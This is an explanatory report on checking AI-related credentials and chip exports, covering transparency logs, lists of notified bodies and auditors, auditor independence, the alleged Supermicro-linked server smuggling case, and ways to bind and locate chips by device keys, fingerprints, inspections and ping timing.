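The DigiNotar fraud lasted as long as it did because Google had no way to see which certificates other companies were issuing in its name. Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, engineers at Google, responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of logs that anyone can read and that operators can add to but not change. An issuer submits each new certificate to a log. The log's operator returns a signed receipt, which commits the operator to adding the certificate, typically within a day. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued website certificates that lack these receipts.

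The design uses a hash tree to stop the log's operator from quietly deleting or changing an entry. The operator hashes each certificate, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains at the top. The operator then signs and publishes that top hash.

A toy log of four certificates shows how this works. Say that their hashes are 12, 45, 7 and 30, and that the rule for joining two hashes is to multiply the left one by 10, add the right one and take the remainder after division by 97. (A real log uses SHA-256, because anyone could cheat with a rule this simple.)

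12 × 10 + 45 = 165, remainder 68  
7 × 10 + 30 = 100, remainder 3  
68 × 10 + 3 = 683, remainder 4

The top hash is 4. Suppose a browser needs to check that the log contains the third certificate. It computes that certificate's hash, 7, itself. The operator sends it only the neighbouring hash, 30, and the hash of the other pair, 68, which together form an inclusion proof. The browser joins 7 and 30 to get 3, joins 68 and 3 to get 4, and confirms that this matches the published top hash. If the operator had swapped the third certificate for one with the hash 8, the same steps would have given 14 instead of 4.

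The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of certificates the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 certificates, so a proof for a log of about one million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The hashes of all the certificates would take about 32 million bytes. For a billion certificates, the proof takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

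A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged, with new entries only at the end. An operator could still show one tree to a victim and another to everybody else. Observers in different places can guard against this by comparing the top hashes they have received.

The logs help only if someone reads the entries. A monitor is a program that downloads every new entry and looks for certain names. Google's monitor searches for google.com, and Google knows which certificates it has ordered, so any other is suspect. In September 2015, Google discovered this way that employees of Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had made certificates for google.com as a test. Symantec first admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates. After Google found more in the logs, Symantec searched again and reported another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains nobody had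 registered.

A log exposes unauthorised certificates but doesn't prevent anyone from issuing them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina made 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when others pointed them out. Cloudflare acknowledged that its monitoring should have caught them. A log also doesn't show whether a claim is true. If an auditor tests a model carelessly and logs the certificate, the inclusion proof is as valid as it would be for a careful test.

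Evaluation certificates would suit a public log. Auditors could watch for certificates in their own names, and customers could refuse any certificate without an inclusion proof. Someone who stole an auditor's key would then have to publish each forgery where the auditor could see it. Export licences are harder to log because they contain business secrets. An agency could add a long random number to each licence and log only the hash of the result, so that nobody could guess the contents and test the guess against the log. The agency would have to monitor the log itself, and a hash that matched nothing in its files would mean that someone else had used its key.

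### Who may certify what

In the spring of 2020, European hospitals urgently needed protective masks and bought them from unfamiliar suppliers on the strength of certificates. BSI, a British certifier that also has a notified body in the Netherlands, learned that manufacturers were selling masks with false certificates in its name. BSI's *Warning* explained that buyers could check a certificate by clicking a link at the bottom of the original PDF or by looking it up in BSI's online directory. The directory is safer if the buyer finds it independently, because a forger can also fake the link in the PDF.

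Other certificates came from real companies that stood by them. *Questionable Paperwork Lets Fake and Faulty Masks Flood Europe* (2020), from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, traced substandard equipment in more than a dozen countries to misleading certificates from European businesses. One buyer, Lithuania's Central Prison Hospital, received 3,000 masks in boxes covered with the CE mark. The European Safety Federation, a trade body quoted by TWinFM, warned that some of the documents people used to justify the CE mark had no legal value.

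A buyer who telephoned one of these companies would have been told that the certificate was genuine, but he also needed to check whether the company had the authority to certify masks. The European Commission keeps a public database, NANDO, for this purpose. According to UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, the database lists every notified body and the activities for which a member state has notified it. A company listed for machinery may have no authority to certify masks.

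The AI Act uses the same system. The Commission must assign each notified body a single number and keep a public, current list of the bodies and their activities, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 35 AI Act Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Omnibus, makes the entries more specific by requiring a country to use a set of codes for types of AI system when it notifies a body. The hospital could then see whether its assessor may certify the kind of system it wants to buy.

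Until 28 January 2028, an assessor missing from the AI Act's list may still be acting lawfully. The Omnibus lets bodies already notified under certain product laws, including the one for medical devices, assess AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, if they meet some of its requirements. They must apply for that designation by the same date. Until then, the hospital would also have to look up the assessor among the notified bodies for medical devices.

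Each member state decides which bodies to notify, through a notifying authority that assesses their competence and then monitors them. According to the Future of Life Institute, only nine member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, by 17 June 2026. There may also be too few assessors. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, has warned that a shortage could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. Long waits for genuine certificates would give suppliers a reason to seek fake ones and buyers a reason to accept them without careful checks.

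California has chosen a lighter method, a public register of AI auditors. The act, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits of AI systems' controls that state law requires. Each auditor gets a unique number and must display it in its advertising. A fraudster could copy the number, so a careful client would contact the auditor through the details in the register.

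The register is weaker evidence of competence than a European notification. Auditors supply their own descriptions, qualifications and working methods. The act requires them to use competent staff, but doesn't require the agency to test anyone before registration. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The register is useful mainly because the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to contest the removal. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney) describes a separate Californian law, SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks.

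Nobody yet accredits independent auditors to check where exported chips go and who uses them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, Avellar (2026) suggests that BIS could accredit them. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar doubts that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would be enough. Accredited auditors could inspect foreign data centres or check buyers' identities while BIS concentrated on suspicious cases. BIS would then have fewer sites to inspect, but it would also have to supervise the private companies doing the audits.

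### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with secure keys, a place on the official list and a perfect record in the public log may still be lenient with a paying client. The AI Act generally lets a provider choose which notified body assesses its system, and these bodies know that a provider who expects a strict assessment can go elsewhere. Checking the certificate can't reveal leniency, because the right issuer signed it for the right object.

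The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also rewarded these auditors for accuracy.

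Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. AI audits may also be harder to improve this way, because two competent auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a developer's safety procedures are adequate, whereas a second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument.

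Attempts to stop clients from choosing their own auditors have met resistance. After credit rating agencies had given top grades to bad mortgage securities, the US Senate voted in 2010 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign agencies to issuers of securities. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to compete on quality, and that investors would mistake the board's choice for a government endorsement. Congress replaced the proposal with a study, and the regulator never introduced the assignment system. An AI regulator that assigned auditors would face the same objections and have few qualified auditors to choose from.

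Existing AI rules mostly leave the client in charge and restrict the auditor's other ties. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 31*, notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess. California's act prohibits auditors from reviewing their own work or taking on clients in whom they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, but a reasonable audit fee does not by itself count as such an interest. Auditors also can't assign an audit to anyone who held a relevant job with the client in the previous 12 months.

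The rule about future jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier draft barred auditors from accepting employment with a client for 12 months after an audit. In the final act, the ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only while an individual is taking part in the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and start work for the developer days later. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an official analysis of a draft that contained the longer ban, records industry opposition to the bill. One reasonable objection to long bans is that many people who can audit an advanced model learned how at an AI company, and they may not take up auditing if it closes off their next job. But a ban that ends with the audit does little to reduce an auditor's motive to please a client who might later hire them.

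Repeat measurements were part of the package that worked in Gujarat, and they can be made no matter who pays for the first audit. AB 1405 doesn't provide for them, but it does require auditors to keep the documents behind their findings for ten years and forbids them to punish employees who report misconduct, so an investigator could reconstruct a bad audit later. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, but the auditor and the client know the most about a lenient audit, and neither has much reason to complain.

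## Tying a registry entry to a physical chip

An honest issuer with a secure signing key can still vouch for the wrong chip, because the chip described in a registry entry may be in a data centre on another continent.

### What a registry would record

A useful entry would give the chip's serial number, maker, owner and site, and list its transfers. For example, it might record that a Malaysian cloud company owns H200 number 1652, keeps it in a data centre in Johor and bought it from a Californian server maker in May 2026. The maker assigns the serial number, so it starts out reliable. The owner supplies most of the rest, and can lie about it or forget to report a sale. A registry could ask both the seller and the buyer to sign each transfer. That would expose a false report by one of them, but not one they agreed on.

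The information for such an entry is currently split between BIS, which keeps the licence applications, and chip and server makers, which keep their sales records. No public system matches the two chip by chip. The certifications in the January 2026 rule don't fill this gap, because most of them concern quantities or companies. Yang and Shah (2026) list them in *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips*. Among other things, an exporter must certify that the US market has enough of the product, that production for China doesn't take factory capacity away from US customers, and that its shipments to China and Macau are no more than half of what it has shipped to US customers for domestic use. Under this limit, an exporter that had shipped 100,000 H200s to US customers for domestic use could send up to 50,000 to China and Macau. BIS could check compliance with the limit from sales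 totals, without identifying individual chips.

Other certifications deal with who will use the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone can verify such certifications inside China, because a buyer can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide the real user.

The proposal closest to a registry is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require notification of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. These notifications would supply the transfer history, the part that today's files cover worst.

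Totals alone can show that chips are unaccounted for but not where they are, as in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processors, but Nvidia's staff found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when they visited its sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or in transit. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't locate any chips. With a serial number for each unaccounted-for chip, an investigator who found one in Shenzhen could trace it back to the importer.

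### The Supermicro-linked case

A registry of serial numbers would still depend on someone comparing the numbers with the hardware. In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a group of men prepared for that kind of comparison. The account below follows the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which states that every fact in it is an allegation.

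The three defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of a US server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). Prosecutors have not charged the company.

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers containing restricted Nvidia chips as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Nobody involved had a licence to send them there. To get the orders past Supermicro's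 compliance team, the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give this as the value smuggled, but the Justice Department has valued the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. The total diverted is probably higher, since the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, says most of the servers ended up in China.

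To hide that the servers were missing, the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of nonworking lookalikes. Supermicro's auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025, and some of the same dummies were later used for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking the dummies, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, and repacking everything.

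The Justice Department doesn't say where the stickers came from. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes a man peeling one off a box to press it onto a different machine. If the stickers came from the real servers, every serial number was genuine, and an inspector who checked them against Supermicro's sales records would have found that they matched. Only the link between each number and the machine it was on was false, because the real servers had already gone to China. The two men needed the labels, the replicas and time to prepare, but no access to Supermicro's factory or computers. The inspector could have exposed the deception by plugging in a server.

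Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, he lied to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection, which it dates to December 2025. The court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, a Taiwanese news report. His plea does not establish the guilt of Chang, who has yet to appear in court according to the same report, or of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and will go on trial in March 2027, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.

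Supermicro announced in August 2026 that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. Gerut points out that the company's first such inquiry, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the dates in the court records suggest that the alleged scheme was already running. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the country's Home Affairs Ministry accused Supermicro in November of limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

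### How many chips go missing

The servers in this case make up about half of the smuggling that Epoch AI, a research institute, could trace to particular allegations. Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, so one of the newer, faster B200 chips counts as more than one H100. By the end of 2025, indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine tenths of that total. Courts have yet to test most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

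Epoch estimates the total number of chips smuggled to China in two ways. The first starts from the known cases, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The last step affects the estimate most. For example, if 200,000 of the alleged chips really went to China, the total would be 250,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of all smuggling, but two million if they had found 10 per cent. Epoch puts the share detected at 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 chips.

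The second method is based on the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024, with 90 per cent confidence) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

Epoch combines the two into a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad don't count towards it.

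Earlier estimates are broadly similar. CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took several of its assumptions about vendors from CNAS, so an error in those assumptions would affect all three.

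Unlike banknotes, chips don't keep returning for inspection, so the number of missing chips will stay uncertain until someone checks a fair sample. How useful that check is depends on what ties each chip to its registry entry.

### Labels and seals

A printed label costs almost nothing and anyone can read it, but it comes off with heat. A label on a server is also weak evidence of what is inside, because someone could remove the graphics processors and leave the case, with its genuine label, for the inspector. A number engraved in the metal would not come off with heat, but a forger could engrave the same number on a replica.

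A tamper-evident seal is a tape, wire or cap that shows damage when someone removes it. A seal across a server's case could show that someone had opened the case since the last inspection. The seal must be hard to replace without detection, or a thief can break it and fit a new one. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used metal seals on containers of nuclear material. It records an image of the random marks inside each seal, and its staff compare the marks with that image when inspectors bring the seal back.

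Seals work better on a container that stays shut for years than on a working server. Data centres open their machines to replace failed parts, and an inspector who finds a broken seal can't tell a repair from a theft. A seal also doesn't show what was in the box when it closed. Someone trustworthy has to see the right chips go in, and if that person works for the exporter, the agency still relies on the exporter's word.

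### Device keys

A device key binds the entry to a secret key stored inside the chip. Like an electronic passport, the chip signs a fresh random number, which a copy without the secret key can't do. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the maker also certifies the chip's public key, and the chip signs statements about itself, such as its serial number.

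If the registry held each chip's public key beside its serial number, an inspector could ask the chip to sign a challenge instead of relying on its label. The dummy servers in the Supermicro-linked case could not have produced a signature. A working chip of the same model would also fail, because it would sign with its own key and the signature wouldn't match the entry. The check could also be done remotely, and timing the replies would put an upper limit on how far away the servers could be.

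The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for secure hardware, points out that check results do nothing for security if they go into a log that nobody reads. A registry would therefore need some consequence for chips that fail or stop responding, such as an inspection or a block on the owner's next licence. The group also notes that a single wrong result can condemn machines worth millions of dollars, so operators won't accept such consequences unless nearly all failures are real.

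A chip can use its device key to answer a check only when it has power and a connection, so a server still in its crate can't respond, and neither can a chip that its owner has switched off for good commercial reasons. A smuggler may also be able to extract the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia's feature for protecting these keys is not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. A smuggler with a well-equipped laboratory can work on the chip for as long as he likes. If he extracts the key, he can install it in a decoy that answers in the chip's place after the chip has left the country.

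### Physical traits of the individual chip

Tiny manufacturing flaws make every chip slightly different, even from others of the same design. A circuit that turns these differences into an identifying number is called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. In one common type, a signal runs along two paths of nominally equal length, and the circuit outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on which path is faster. A few hundred such comparisons produce a pattern that even the maker can't choose in advance. There is also no stored key for a thief to read, because the pattern exists only while the circuit has power.

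Some of these races are nearly ties. Changes in temperature or supply voltage, or ageing of the silicon, can flip the result, according to *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026). Designers therefore use only the races with a clear winner and accept a match with a few errors.

Today's AI chips may be identifiable without a special circuit, because ordinary programs can measure traits the chips already have. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two chips of the same model. Their average times to fetch data from a shared memory on the chip were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. But the times for each chip's 142 individual processing units differed by up to 37.7 cycles between the chips, while repeated measurements of the same chip varied by only a few thousandths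 of a cycle. A program could tell the two apart every time. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that a similar fingerprint stayed stable while the chip worked at full load. Its two chips were different products, which makes them easier to tell apart.

In the largest of these experiments, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider. Their program makes a chip's processing units all try to add 1 to a shared counter at once, and records the number each unit reads. Since small physical differences affect which unit reaches the counter first, the list of numbers is characteristic of the chip.

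Suppose that four units race. Chip A's registered result is 3, 1, 4, 2 and chip B's is 1, 4, 2, 3. A chip that claims to be A now returns 3, 2, 4, 1. The verifier adds up the differences, position by position:

Distance to A: 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2  
Distance to B: 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8

The new result is closer to A, so the verifier accepts the claim. Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each chip for each of two random starting numbers, or seeds. They treated eight of the ten runs as the registration and tested whether the other two identified the right chip. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and using the better match of two runs gave no errors.

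The perfect score came from only 24 chips. The 95 per cent confidence interval for paired runs goes down to 98.5 per cent, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent, or 150 mistakes among 10,000 chips. A larger registry would also contain more chips that are nearly alike. The experiment only matched each chip to the closest one in the registry, but an inspector also has to recognise a chip that isn't registered, and that chip will have a closest match too. The inspector therefore needs a limit on the distance that counts as a match. It must be low enough to reject unregistered chips but high enough to accept registered ones, even though two runs on the same chip occasionally differed widely.

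The seed serves the same purpose as the random number in a key check, because a different seed produces a different race. But nobody can calculate the right answer from a public key, so the registry has to record the answers before the chip is sold and use each seed only once. A run takes about 2.9 seconds. Weekly checks for five years need 260 seeds, and at eight runs per seed the registration would take about 100 minutes per chip, or 1.7 million hours of chip time for a million chips.

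Tee and Happel have not tested whether the fingerprint survives transport, restarts, years of use or large changes in temperature. They also don't know whether someone who has the chip could build a simulation that reproduces its responses fast enough to pass. They suggest keeping several different fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that a smuggler who has learned to imitate one can't be sure of passing the next. For now, a physical fingerprint makes most sense as a second check on a chip whose key may have leaked.

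| Binding | What the inspector checks | What a cheat needs | Must the chip be running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | The number on the case | The label and some heat, or a printer | No |
| Tamper-evident seal | Damage, and marks unique to the seal | A convincing replacement, or control over the first sealing | No |
| Device key | A signed answer to a random number | The extracted key, or a way to relay the question to the real chip | Yes |
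| Physical traits | The distance from a registered measurement | A fast enough simulation, or a relay; nobody has yet tested how hard this is | Yes |

### Inspections and the value of surprise

An inspector on site can count servers, open them and switch them on. Avellar considers such visits effective but says they take so much staff time that they should be reserved for high-risk exports. BIS has little to spend on them. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

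In a video inspection, the owner walks through the building with a camera while an auditor gives directions. This costs much less than a visit, but Avellar warns that it is easier to stage or manipulate. A cheating owner could film dummy servers or use AI to generate a video of a data centre that doesn't exist. Unexpected instructions, such as to turn left or open the third server from the bottom, help against a prepared video, though they help less as video generation gets faster. Asking the servers to sign a random number helps against both dummy servers and generated video, but the chips that sign it may be in a different building from the one on screen.

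An agency could also pick some serial numbers and ask the owner to mail those chips to a laboratory. Staff there could take their time measuring each chip's physical traits and looking for signs that someone had tried to extract its key. The owner loses the use of the chips in the meantime and may get them back damaged. A mail-in inspection also reveals little about location. An owner with four weeks to comply could have an H200 flown back from China first, and the laboratory would confirm that the chip is genuine without learning where it had been.

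Advance notice weakens both visits and video calls. The people who allegedly prepared for the Commerce Department's inspection in the Supermicro-linked case evidently expected it. With a few days' warning, a company missing half its chips can also move the other half between sites ahead of the inspector, changing the labels on the way. Visiting all the sites on the same day would prevent this. Device keys would too, because the relocated chips couldn't produce the missing chips' signatures.

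Surprise inspections are hard to carry out abroad because US officials generally need the host government's consent to inspect a company. BIS announced in October 2022 that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start adding the company to a list of parties it could not verify. That delay leaves ample time to set up a warehouse to look legitimate. Epoch AI quotes a press report about a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff. Anyone who knew the threshold could also have prepared for the visit, or avoided it by splitting the order.

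Even if the agency can't keep the date of an inspection secret, it can avoid revealing which chips it will check. An inspector who arrives with a random list of serial numbers and asks for signed answers within the hour gives the owner much less chance to prepare. Avellar recommends cheap remote checks for all chips, combined with a visit when something looks wrong.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't test every server in a large data centre, but they don't have to. Let f be the share of fakes, d the chance that one check recognises a fake, and n the number of servers checked. A randomly chosen server is a fake that the inspector recognises with probability f × d. The chance that one check finds nothing is therefore 1 − fd, and the chance that n checks all find nothing is (1 − fd)ⁿ. So the chance of catching at least one fake is:

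1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

Suppose that 5 per cent of the servers are fakes and the inspector checks 59. If every check is perfect (d = 1), the result is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.95, or about 95 per cent.

The formula doesn't include the size of the data centre, so 59 checks work as well for 100,000 servers as for 10,000. They work even better when there are few servers. With only 100 servers, five of them fake, checking 59 different ones finds at least one fake 99 per cent of the time.

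Now suppose that the inspector only glances at each server and recognises one fake in five (d = 0.2):

1 − 0.99⁵⁹ = 0.45, or about 45 per cent.

The inspector would have to check 299 servers instead of 59 to get back to 95 per cent. He would need to check the same number if his check were perfect but only 1 per cent of the servers were fake, because the formula depends on the product of f and d.

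If d is zero, no number of checks will help. An inspector who reads serial numbers in a warehouse full of dummies with genuine stickers will find that every one matches, whether he reads 59 or 5,000. Pressing the power button would have raised d to nearly 1 for the dummies that prosecutors describe, with far less effort than checking a larger sample.

The formula also assumes that the inspector picks servers at random and that the checks are independent. If the owner chooses which racks to show, he will choose racks without fakes, and f will be zero. The checks are often not independent either, because a replica good enough to fool an inspector once will probably fool him again. A d of 0.2 may mean that one inspector in five recognises this kind of fake and the other four never do, in which case the chance of detection stays at about 20 per cent however many servers an inspector examines.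 Using two different tests, such as a signed answer and a physical fingerprint, protects against this better than repeating one of them.

More checks also produce more false alarms. The single-run error rate in the H200 experiment was 1.2 per cent. If a fingerprint test wrongly failed genuine chips at that rate, an honest owner who submitted 59 chips would have about a 51 per cent chance of at least one failure. Repeating each failed test would bring that chance below 1 per cent if the errors were independent, but a chip that has aged since its registration might fail both times. The agency should therefore open the server and inspect the chip before it accuses anyone of smuggling.

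## Checking where a chip is

A chip's signature on a random number identifies the chip but doesn't show where it is. Ping-based location verification checks the location by timing the chip's answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a few milliseconds must be close to whoever sent the number.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a new random number and records the time. The chip signs the number with its device key and returns the signature. The landmark records when the signature arrives and checks it against the chip's public key. The landmark uses only its own clock, so nobody can cheat by changing the chip's clock.

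Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Suppose that the chip is d km from the landmark and takes s milliseconds to sign. The signal has to travel the distance twice, so the round trip takes at least:

r = 2d/200 + s = d/100 + s

The distance is therefore at most 100 × (r − s). The landmark can't observe s, but s can't be less than zero, so:

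d ≤ 100r

A reply after 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables take detours and routers and signing add delays. An agency could get a tighter limit by subtracting an estimate of these delays, but the result would then depend on the estimate. If the agency subtracts 5 milliseconds for signing and a smuggler gets the chip to sign in 1, the chip can be up to 400 km beyond the calculated limit.

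The figure of 100r also assumes that signals travel at their usual speed in fibre. Microwave links and hollow-core fibres carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an agency that expects well-funded opponents should use 150r instead. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's introduction to the subject, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, warns that private fibre lines can beat the speeds usual on the public internet. This is a problem for systems that estimate distance from typical speeds, but not for a limit based on the fastest possible signal.

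### A chip declared in Malaysia

Suppose that a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that its owner has declared to be in Johor, 30 km away. The signal's round trip takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but routers and signing bring the total to 3 milliseconds. The chip is therefore within 300 km of Singapore. This proves that the chip isn't in China, but not that it is in Malaysia, because that range also includes Singapore and part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra.

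Now suppose that the chip is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore. Its reply takes at least 26 milliseconds, and perhaps 40 with detours. A 40-millisecond reply means that the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, which includes both Shenzhen and Johor. The owner has failed to show that the chip is nearby, but this doesn't prove that it is in China.

Congestion could also push the reply time to 40 milliseconds for a chip that really is in Johor. The landmark can allow for this by sending a hundred pings and keeping the fastest reply, because congestion varies from ping to ping while the distance stays the same. If the agency sets the limit at 10 milliseconds, a chip in Johor needs only one reply in a hundred to meet it, and a chip in Shenzhen is too far away to ever do so.

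The owner can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. If the chip in Johor waits an extra 10 milliseconds, its distance limit grows from 300 km to 1,300 km. A chip could look closer than it is only by replying before the ping arrived, and a new random number for each ping prevents that.

A smuggler can hide where a chip is by delaying its replies. A landmark in Hong Kong, about 30 km from Shenzhen, might get a reply in 2 milliseconds, which would place the chip within 200 km of Hong Kong and rule out Malaysia. The smuggler can prevent this by holding every reply to Hong Kong for 30 milliseconds. But he can't speed up the replies to Singapore, so he can't fake proof that the chip is near there. An agency should therefore ask owners to prove that a chip is near its declared site, rather than rely on detecting it near a forbidden one.

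Servers have reportedly taken a similar route. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a Bloomberg report that found Nvidia Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply over fibre to a query from Singapore would have taken at least 38 milliseconds.

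The location check depends on the device key staying in the chip. A decoy in Johor without the key would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal the forwarding. A decoy with the extracted key could answer at once, and the arithmetic would then be correct for the decoy's location, not the chip's.

### How precise the method is

IAPS puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the network. Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz reported a median error below 100 km in 2022. More landmarks generally help because a chip is more likely to be near one. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, earlier research suggests that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

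An error of 100 km hardly matters in Johor, but it matters near a Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a landmark in the same city would have to receive a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out. If signing alone takes longer than that, no chip in Hanoi can pass, even if its owner is honest. The agency would have to allow for signing time or send an inspector.

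### Satellites and internet addresses

Satellite positioning is far more precise, with an error of about 3 to 100 metres by IAPS's figures. But the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They are also easy to fake, with equipment that IAPS says can cost as little as $200. The receiver calculates its position from whatever signals reach it, so an owner who fakes them could make the chip sign a precise but false position, even one in another country.

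Other methods infer a chip's location from nearby mobile phone masts or from its internet address. Masts can place a device within about 50 to 500 metres in most cities, but reading their signals would usually mean adding an antenna to the chip. Using the internet address requires no new hardware, but the owner can hide the chip's location by routing traffic through another country.

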